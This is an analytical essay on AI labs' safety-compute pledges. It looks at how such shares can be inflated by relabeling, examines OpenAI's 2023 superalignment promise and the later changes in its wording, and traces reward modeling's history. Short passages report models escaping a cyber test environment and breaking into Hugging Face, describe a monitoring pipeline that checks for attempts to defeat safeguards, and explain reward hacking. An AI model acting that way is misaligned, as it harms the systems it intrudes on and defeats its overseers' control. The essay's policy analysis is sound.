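# Counting capabilities work as safety research to meet a promised safety share

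## What a promised safety share is and how it can be met on paper

Capabilities research makes AI models more generally able, or makes such progress cheaper or faster. Safety research aims to keep models from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a model pursues something nobody intended. A safety-share pledge is an AI company's promise to spend a stated fraction of its research resources on safety research. The resource is usually compute, the processor time used to train and run models, but it can also be money or staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to safety research. A former safety researcher there said the company had not kept the promise, and its chief executive later reaffirmed it, according to the same article.

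To check a promised percentage, an outsider needs to know which work counts as safety research (the numerator), what total the company divides by (the denominator), what period it averages over, and who classifies the work. Who classifies it matters because a researcher filing a job, a manager preparing a report and an outside auditor may each classify the same project differently. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report and third-party auditors to verify what they report. The auditors would check that the compute they can see went where the company claims, and that no compute is hidden from them. Hidden compute would distort the share because it would be missing from the denominator.

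Most proposals settle only some of this. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications at the time dealt with safety. Their numerator is a broad list of nine research areas that includes robustness, bias mitigation, and tests of general abilities such as long-term planning. Their denominator is the AI research and development budget. They describe the one-third as comparable to funding for capabilities, which is true only if a good part of the remaining two-thirds goes to neither safety nor capabilities. They don't specify the period over which the share is measured or who would classify the work. These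 are minor omissions in a short consensus paper, but a company that agreed to the proposal would have to decide both points itself.

A later proposal ties the share to a level of capability. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asked for a quarter of compute to go to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the share rising after that. The index is the research organization Epoch AI's composite score of model ability, and the post lists GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model it considers, at 169. The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20–30% of capital costs at the low end. To set the threshold, ptd compared the $700 billion in damage from Chernobyl with the $3–6 billion from what is arguably the costliest AI attack so far, and assumed that danger doubles every five index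 points. Those sums are about seven or eight doublings apart, which puts the threshold between 203 and 208. ptd called the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the 25% obviously not enough.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI progress, also proposes 25% of compute, as a legal minimum for safety research whose results companies must publish. The minimum would start near 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to 25% after a trial period. A third of a budget, a quarter of compute at some future capability level, and a quarter of compute after a trial period can't be ranked by their percentages alone.

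### A lab that moves nothing

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of research compute a year. Six go to work that everyone calls safety, such as searching a trained model for hidden goals. Eight go to reward modeling, which means training a model to score another model's outputs so that the scores can steer further training. Five go to reliability, or making models fail less often in ordinary use, and three go to agent evaluation, which tests how well a system carries out multi-step tasks with tools. The remaining 78 go to other work. The lab promises a safety share of 20%. A year later its allocation is the same, but it reports 22% because it counts reward modeling, reliability and agent evaluation as safety.

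It met the promise partly by **reclassifying existing work**, which means counting more projects as safety research without changing the definition. Suppose the definition is "research into making models act as people intend". Reward modeling easily fits, and counting it raises the share from 6% to 14%. Agent evaluation also fits once someone describes it as a check on dangerous autonomy, and counting it raises the share to 17%.

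The last five percentage points come from **widening the category**. The lab changes "safety" to "safety and reliability" in its next annual report, which brings the share to 22%. A wide category is not in itself a sign of bad faith, since the list from Bengio and colleagues would have included robustness and much evaluation from the start. But they attached that list to a demand for one-third, which this lab still misses by a long way. A lab that combines the broad category from one proposal with the lower percentage from a proposal that defines safety more narrowly ends up with a pledge that is easier to meet than either. Fist, Khan and colleagues use an even wider category in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, where they want companies that cross a risk threshold to shift resources toward making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. They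 have reasons for joining the two and are not proposing a safety share, but a company could meet a pledge worded that way by serving more customers.

**Choosing a smaller denominator** also raises the share. Suppose 30 of the lab's 78 other units go into one large training run for its next product. Someone can plausibly argue that a production run is manufacturing, not research, and leave it out of the total. The total then falls to 70, and 14 units of safety research and reward modeling make exactly 20%. The lab no longer needs to argue that reliability or agent evaluation counts as safety research.

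**Deferring the spending** requires a pledge with a long period. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute a year and promises 20% over four years, or 80 units. It can use 6 a year for safety for three years, truthfully saying each time that the pledge is still running, but 62 of its 100 units must then go to safety in the last year. With flat compute, this is probably self-defeating. If compute instead doubles every year, the four years bring 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, and the lab owes 300 in total. Three years at 6% cover 42 of them, and the remaining 258 are about 32% of the last year's compute. Growth reduces the share needed to catch up, but safety researchers still go without the deferred compute for three years, when they might have used it to find something out. Deferral and a smaller denominator are not strictly relabeling, since no project changes its name, but they belong beside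 it because the reported number comes out the same.

**Counting operating compute as research** brings in compute from outside the 100 units. A company that serves a model to the public also runs classifiers, smaller models that check the traffic for misuse. Designing a better classifier is research, but running the existing one on every request is closer to paying for security guards. If the lab adds the compute used to run its classifiers to the numerator alone, 14 units are enough to raise its safety share from 6% to 20%. If it is more careful and adds that compute to the denominator too, it needs 17.5 units.

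How much this matters in practice depends on the size of that bill, and there is at least a worked example from people trying to design honest disclosures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, print a specimen disclosure for a company that has not slowed down: 64% of all compute on capabilities research, 4% on research with minimal benefit to capabilities, another 4% on safeguard classifiers, and the rest on customers or idle. They keep the classifiers on a line of their own. A company that did not could choose among these shares:

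| What it counts as safety | What it divides by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capabilities research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11.1% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, though the arithmetic in every row is correct. The separate line for classifiers can also be disputed. AI Futures Project, which published Dean and Larsen's proposal on its blog, had earlier said that safety compute could be used for better monitoring of running systems, among other things.

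### Intent, drift and disagreement

The invented lab could have reached its 22% in different ways. In the worst case, someone saw that the share was 6%, knew the deadline was near, and renamed projects to close the gap. Critics call presenting capabilities progress as safety progress "safetywashing", and the term fits this case best.

The reported safety share can also drift upward without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose that a job filed under safety gets its processors sooner, or spares a manager an awkward conversation at the quarterly review. People will then tend to file borderline jobs under safety. If two units a quarter change category that way, 16 will have moved after two years, and the reported share will have risen from 6% to 22% without any single decision large enough for anyone to remember. Dean and Larsen list misclassified capabilities compute among the failures that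 can happen without explicit deception. They classify it as Goodharting, in which a measure stops being accurate once people aim at it.

Honest disagreement about what counts as safety research differs from the earlier cases because more candor would not remove it. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find the line very hard to draw, partly because the company knows more and partly because the ambiguity is real. Two researchers can know everything about the lab's reward-modeling project and still disagree. One may count it as safety because learning what people want from their judgments is close to the heart of the safety problem, while the other may count it as capabilities because it makes a chatbot pleasant enough to sell. Work that plausibly advances both is called dual-use, and the researcher who counts it as safety is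 not cheating. But if the company adopts her view only after making its promise, the reported safety share still rises.

These are hard to tell apart from outside by looking at any one project. The direction of changes is a better clue. People who are honestly unsure what counts as safety work should sometimes move projects out of that category, so it is suspicious if a company only ever moves them in. Gradual drift would produce the same pattern as a deliberate plan, though, and an investigator needs dates and internal messages to distinguish them. This is one reason to write down the four parts of a pledge before the first report. A company can then defend a generous reading of its definition that would otherwise make it look guilty even if it were only confused.

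### Two tests that come apart

Suppose all parties agree that a project is safety research. There are still two questions to ask of it, and people run them together.

Safety research can have a capabilities externality, meaning that it increases general capability as a side effect. A team looking for the training examples that teach a model to state falsehoods may end up with a method for cleaning data, and cleaner data makes the next model better at everything. For its modeling, AI Futures Project imagines a company that spends 70% of its compute on outside customers, 25% on published safety research and 5% on capabilities. It assumes that the safety research produces as much capabilities progress as spending another 5% on capabilities directly. Under that assumption, the company's effective capabilities effort is double what it reports. When the official capabilities budget is small, even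 a modest spillover from a large safety budget can matter a great deal.

The other question is whether the work is additional, meaning that the company would not have done it without the pledge. The term is also used for carbon offsets, where a buyer wants to know whether the forest would have been left standing anyway. The invented lab needs reward models to ship its product, so it would have spent those eight units without the pledge. They are therefore not additional, even if all safety researchers agree that reward modeling is safety research.

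A project can pass either test and fail the other. An interpretability study (an attempt to work out what happens inside a model) that the lab scheduled a year before its pledge may have no effect on capabilities but also no additionality. A new oversight project that exists only because of the pledge is fully additional, but it may make training markedly cheaper. Externalities depend on the work and its results, whereas additionality depends on what the company would have done without the promise. Establishing that usually requires a baseline from before the announcement.

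A lab that already spent 20% on safety before anyone asked would score zero on additionality, while one that climbed from 2% to 10% would score well. Additionality is therefore a good measure of whether a pledge changed anything but a bad measure of which lab does more safety research, so a reader would want to see both the level and the change. The invented lab's level is 6% on the narrow reading and 22% on the wide one, and its change is zero on both.

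### Why automated labor loosens the labels

When people did all the research, it was somewhat hard for a company to divert its safety share to other work. A specialist in interpretability has a team, a publication record and opinions about her work, so moving her to product training takes months, and she may resign. She would also notice if the company misdescribed her project.

AI agents remove much of that friction. Given different instructions, the same model, working in the same code on the same processors, can look for signs of deception in the morning and tune a training run in the afternoon. Dean and Larsen's scheme counts evaluations, coding agents and the attempts models make during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as internal inference, all of which the company has to divide between capabilities and safety. Much of it is hard to classify. For example, an agent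 that repairs a shared testing tool helps whoever uses it next, whether for capabilities or safety work.

Labels can also go out of date. For example, an agent might build a set of difficult tasks to find out whether a model is dangerous, and the company would correctly file the compute under safety. If another team uses the tasks as training material two months later, the compute now serves capabilities, even though the original entry was honest. The record-keeping that Dean and Larsen propose is meant to catch such cases. Entries for inference record whether the output feeds into training, and entries for research jobs identify the agent that started the job and any further agents the job started. Whether a label is still correct then depends on a chain of uses that someone has to trace.

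However, agents leave transcripts, unless the company has chosen not to keep them, whereas a human researcher's change of mind leaves no trace. AI Futures Project thinks that, with some iteration, auditors could learn to read an agent's activity and judge whether it amounts to AI research. It is warier of exemptions for safety research, and would drop them if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a classification that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it. With agents, a company may be able to reframe an activity just by adding a line to the prompt, and someone then has to read the transcripts to check it.

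## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI made the best-known safety-share pledge in July 2023. People still did most of a lab's research then, so finding out what a team was working on didn't require an agent's transcripts. Even so, within thirteen months the company, its former staff and five US senators had given different accounts of who would receive the compute, over what period, and out of what total.

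### The sentence and its parts

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and its chief scientist. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Leike and Sutskever wrote that they had no solution for aligning superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than the humans supervising them. They announced a new team, Superalignment, to look for a solution within four years, mainly by building an automated alignment researcher. For work on this problem, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

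"Secured to date" fixes the total as of July 5, 2023, so compute OpenAI bought later doesn't increase the amount it promised. The meaning of "secured" is less clear. It could cover only the chips OpenAI could use that day, or also capacity it had contracted for but not yet received. Companies can contract for computing capacity years before it is available, so the two totals might be far apart, and OpenAI gave no figure for either.

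"Over the next four years" sets a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule for providing the compute before then. The phrase is also awkwardly placed. A reader who misses "to date" can attach the four years to "secured" and think OpenAI promised a fifth of all the compute it would obtain by 2027. The South China Morning Post left "to date" out of its paraphrase, and its headline described the mission as using a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

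Leike and Sutskever said the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". They called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, from developing methods to scaling them up to deployment. They said the team's work was in addition to existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation, bias, overreliance and other risks. They didn't say who would decide which work counted toward the 20%.

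### A team, a problem or a company

People have variously understood the promised compute to be for the Superalignment team, for the problem OpenAI set up the team to solve, or for all safety work at the company.

Many people understandably took the compute to be for the team, since the post's opening paragraph announces the team and the 20% in a single sentence and assigns the compute to "this effort". Shapira's opinion piece from the same month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, said that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute to its superalignment team. OpenAI's own people also did little to prevent the misreading of the total. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", without the qualifier about the date.

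Still, in the fuller sentence Leike and Sutskever promise compute to a problem rather than to a team. If they had meant the whole 20% for one team, it would be odd to mention right afterwards that many other teams would contribute. Those teams might have been expected to use their own compute, but Leike and Sutskever didn't write that. On this reading, a job counts toward the 20% if it helps with systems too capable for people to supervise, whichever team runs it. An experiment on a small present-day model can qualify, because the post describes using today's models to study many of these problems.

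The promise is much harder to read as covering all safety work, because Leike and Sutskever's post treated bias, disinformation and the safety of current models as separate matters that others at the company were already handling. A defender could reply that the sentence separating them is about the team's work and doesn't mention compute, that "scaling them up to deployment" includes a good deal of product work, and that making ChatGPT behave is practice for making its successors behave. Those are fair arguments for counting some borderline work, but they don't justify counting all safety work. A filter that keeps ChatGPT from spreading disinformation doesn't become research on superintelligence just because the company cares about both.

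So the text suggests that OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It could also mean the team working on that problem, but it is very unlikely to mean all safety work. Even so, it is hard to decide which work counts toward the problem. In 2023 Leike and Sutskever named reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF (training a model against a reward model fitted to human preferences), as a technique that would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists improving reward models among the company's core alignment techniques for its most capable systems. Whether such work counts toward the 2023 promise depends on whether the reward models can judge things that people can't.

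### Twenty percent of a fixed stock

Even if everyone agrees that OpenAI promised the compute for work on the alignment problem, it is still unclear how much compute the company owes. "Secured" compute is a stock of machines or contracts, while research uses compute hour by hour, so someone has to convert one into the other.

One way to convert the promise into a yearly share is to treat the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 as a fixed quantity, equal to what the company could use in a year at that time. A fifth of that quantity spread over four years is 5% of it a year. Another way is to treat the compute as machines and set a fifth of them aside for all four years, which gives 20% of their output every year and four times as much compute in total. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team who said that nobody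 had told the team which was meant. According to that source, the promise could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

The growth of compute matters more than any of these choices. Take the July 2023 stock as one unit and suppose that OpenAI's yearly use starts at one unit and triples each year. That rate is only an illustration. The columns on the right give the promised compute as a share of each year's use:

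| Year | Units used | 5% of the stock a year | 1% for three years, then 17% | A fifth of the machines throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| All four | 40 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |

If the promised compute is spread evenly over the four years, it falls from 5% of the company's use in the first year to 0.2% in the fourth. It totals 0.2 units out of 40. A company that gave the problem a fifth of its actual use each year would use 8 units on it, forty times as much, which is roughly what someone who had only seen the headlines would expect. If use grows more slowly, doubling each year, the share still falls to about 0.6% in the fourth year.

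Delay also has a different effect here than on a promised share of each year's compute. The hypothetical lab that put off a promise of 20% of its growing compute had to give up about a third of its final year's supply to catch up. OpenAI owes a fixed amount, so the longer it waits, the smaller the share of that year's compute it 
has to give up. In the example, it could leave 17 of the 20 points to the fourth year and still give up only 0.6% of that year's use.

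OpenAI's actual growth is hard to measure on this scale, but its later contracts are very large. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed a commitment to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, another for $300 billion from Oracle, and a September 2025 agreement to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. All three are new commitments made after the July 2023 cutoff, so they fall outside the total.

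A company has decent reasons to promise a fixed amount. It can deliver a share of the compute it has already secured, whereas a share of future compute depends on deals that may fall through. Researchers can also plan around a known quantity. And a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 stock was a great deal of compute for a team that, by Kahn's count, still had only about 25 people when the company disbanded it. But people take a percentage as a measure of priority, and a fixed amount stops being one once the company has grown tenfold.

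### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and then Leike resigned. Within days Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team's compute came through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra processors for projects that came up between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one, but one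 source said the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

These people spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or equity, and it is unclear how many of them had seen the budgets. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name after resigning, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman then returned. Another disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team lost compute partly because it no longer had Sutskever, the only person with the standing to argue for it.

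A more specific figure appeared in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Old chips do less work per hour, so a share counted in chips would overstate the team's share of computation.

Assuming the 1–2% is a share of the company's use in the first year, how far it falls short depends on the schedule. If OpenAI meant to set aside 20% of its compute throughout, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was promised. If OpenAI meant to provide an even 5% a year, the team got between a fifth and two-fifths. If it meant to leave most of the compute to the fourth year, the team was on schedule. Kahn's finding has the same weakness. The team existed for about ten months, and an even schedule would have given it only about 4% of the July 2023 stock by then, which is also far below 20%.

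The refusals are better evidence than the percentages. If OpenAI had been planning in good faith to provide most of the compute later, it could have told the team so and given it a date for the rest. Kahn's source says no one ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. OpenAI then reassigned the remaining staff, which left no team to receive the rest by the fourth year. OpenAI broke its promise if it promised the compute to the team, but if it promised the compute for work on the problem, whoever did it, the company still had three years left, though it had just closed what it had called its chief bet.

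### The reply to the senators

In a letter dated July 22 (US Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". They cited the original post and Kahn's article. But their question left out the cutoff date and referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment, so OpenAI could answer yes to an easier commitment than the one it had made. If the answer was yes, they asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking, and they asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

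Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators that the company would continue to uphold its promise. According to Kwon, the promise wasn't limited to one team but was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". His passage on the promise doesn't include a figure for what the company had spent so far. Altman posted a shorter version on August 1, which NDTV reproduced.

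The wording changed in several places over those thirteen months:

| Statement | Share of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Next four years | Solving superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | None given | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | A "multi-year period" | AI safety, across the company |
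| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | None given | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon and Altman also changed "20%" to "at least 20%". Altman's version sounds larger than the original because readers will naturally take "the computing resources" to mean all of them, but its stated purpose is much easier to satisfy. "Efforts" is also broader than "research" and can include the daily running of safety systems, which solving an open problem normally wouldn't. Kwon's letter kept the restriction to compute already secured, but only through the tense of a verb. A senator who had asked about 20% of the company's resources could easily miss it and take the answer as a plain yes.

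One outside critic called Kwon's account gaslighting, saying that everyone inside and outside the company had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. The critic later posted a correction saying that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the team, but still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by refusing the team compute, or even a plan for getting it. The corrected view seems about right. Kwon was correct that the promise didn't belong to a single team, but the 2023 post doesn't support his further claim that it covered all safety efforts.

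The two categories may differ by a lot of compute. Dean and Larsen's example company puts 4% of all its compute into research with minimal benefit to capabilities. If the company used as much compute in the first year as was in the original stock, and its use tripled each year, it would have used the whole 0.2 units about six weeks into the third year without changing how it divided its compute, provided all of that research counted. It is unclear how much of it would count as superintelligence alignment. A company that already did a normal amount of safety work would be very unlikely to break the company-wide version of OpenAI's promise.

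It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI widened the category on purpose. The timing looks bad, because the company could no longer keep a promise made to a team it had disbanded, and the wider reading solved that problem. But if nobody ever settled how to calculate the 20%, nobody may have settled which work counted either, and Kwon may have been reporting what some executives had assumed all along. "Always intended" is a claim about what people thought in July 2023, so budget papers from that summer could confirm or refute it.

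OpenAI's executives were also changing what they wanted from safety work. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, relied much more on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. Altman later told The New Yorker, according to Tech Brew, that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Testing models under development is a different purpose from the one OpenAI gave for the 20%, though someone can sincerely favor it, and many researchers do think that testing real systems teaches more than theorizing about imaginary ones.

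### Monitoring as a possible safety cost

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, estimating that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The percentage varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after two events. In July, models being tested for offensive cyber skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities.

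The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces in one step. The detectors pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and its full sequence of actions. The investigators check for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all tool use by Astra, and for reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools in models at least as capable as its Sol model.

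*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) correctly describes the figure as an addition to the cost of what the system covers. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this addition. The monitoring couldn't take up 20% of the company's compute. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it ran at the same rate, the overhead would be a sixth of the total, or about 17%. If monitored inference took up a quarter of all compute before the overhead, the monitoring would be a little under 5% of the new total.

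OpenAI did not connect this overhead to the 2023 promise when it announced the monitoring, and the two figures match by coincidence. But the monitoring shows what a loose definition could include, because it is plainly a safety effort and uses a lot of compute. In the example in which use triples every year, the company uses 27 units in the fourth year, which began in July 2026. If only one of those units, about 4% of the year's use, were monitored inference, the overhead would be 0.2 units, which is the entire four-year promise.

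Under the original wording, most of that bill shouldn't count. Designing a monitor that can catch a model smarter than its overseers falls within superintelligence alignment, but running it is an operating cost, as with the misuse classifiers. The monitoring isn't additional either, since the breach and the Astra results gave OpenAI enough reason to pay for it even without the 20% promise.

Operating compute, such as compute used for monitoring, isn't work on the problem that Leike and Sutskever described. A defender of counting it could say that monitoring actual frontier models produces knowledge about misbehavior that no laboratory study would, and that crediting only research rewards publishing papers over protecting people. That is a reasonable argument for reporting operating compute on its own line.

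### The trial and the remaining months

NeuronFeed reports Rosie Campbell's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Campbell joined the company in 2021 and left in 2024 after it disbanded both Superalignment and her own team, which worked on readiness for highly capable AI. She testified that OpenAI had been research-focused but had become more product-focused, and that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Her account fits with what Kahn's sources said about priorities, but it concerns culture and procedure and doesn't help in calculating how much compute went to safety.

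The outcome of Musk's lawsuit doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its compute promise either. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding commitments by becoming more commercial, and OpenAI could win it whether it had spent 20% of its 2023 compute on alignment or none.

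To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured on July 5, 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and which projects it counted as such. OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, so it probably has the records needed to calculate how much it has used. It also has until July 2027 to fulfill the promise. In the tripling example, a company that had used none of the promised compute by early October 2026 could still deliver the full amount with about 1% of the compute it would use in the remaining nine months.

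## Reward modeling: alignment research that became a product method

Reward modeling began as alignment research, and within five years OpenAI was using it to improve models it sold. It is the largest disputed item in the invented lab's budget, at eight of 100 units, so how the lab classifies it affects the safety share more than how the lab classifies reliability or agent evaluation.

### How the method works

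Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that is high when the system has done well. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody can write a formula for a clean table or a helpful answer, and a crude formula often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's choices instead. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the system trained to get high scores from it. The person kept judging new clips throughout training, partly to keep the system from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an hour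 of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The paper's method was useful for both safety and commercial products from the start. Christiano and colleagues said that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step toward addressing worries about systems whose objectives don't match human values. They also wanted to make human oversight cheap enough to use on state-of-the-art systems, which a company needs if it wants its systems to do difficult jobs for customers.

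In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. In the first of three stages, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. For each pair, the reward model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

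loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred, and y₂ is the other one. The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that the labeler prefers y₁. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the reward model scores the preferred answer higher by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores that answer lower by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and training changes the scores accordingly. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

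The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the imitation-trained model from the first stage gives it. The second term penalizes the model for differing from that earlier one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty for that answer is about 4.6β.

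The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that people ranked. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, and a model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce text that scores well but that nobody would like. Researchers call this reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard language tasks.

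### A small model that people preferred to a large one

In InstructGPT's best-known result, labelers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The test prompts came from OpenAI customers whose data Ouyang and colleagues had kept out of training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

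These numbers mostly measure usefulness. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, and brainstorming was another large category. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm. In the final evaluations, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but most everyday requests for a story or a summary don't test either very hard.

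The safety results were mixed. On tasks limited to information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request, and its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on bias. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which human raters had preferred to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

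The training also took little compute. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models would be a better investment than training larger ones, an argument that could also be made on purely commercial grounds.

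In a footnote, they acknowledged that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deployment, but said that companies do this to make a model perform well for a specific use, not to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. A compute log wouldn't show that difference in purpose.

### Did the early work speed up AI?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021 and defended the research in 2023. By his account, his team developed the method until it looked ready for production. Some members then began applying it in production and became a separate team.

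He argues that researchers have to build the basic solution before they can productively study the harder problems it leaves unsolved. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning a reward from an expensive overseer.

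Much of Christiano's defense has held up. Engineers now run into and measure reward hacking in large language models, which they couldn't do until someone had trained such a model against a reward model. But safety researchers didn't necessarily have to do that training. One reader of the defense tentatively suggested leaving RLHF to capabilities researchers, who needed it for their products anyway, while safety researchers worked on the problems it wouldn't solve.

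Christiano answers that doing RLHF earlier let people start on the next step earlier. But he concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. So safety researchers could have worked on other things while they waited for others to build the baseline. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. It weakens the case for doing RLHF as early as 2017, but not the case for doing it at all.

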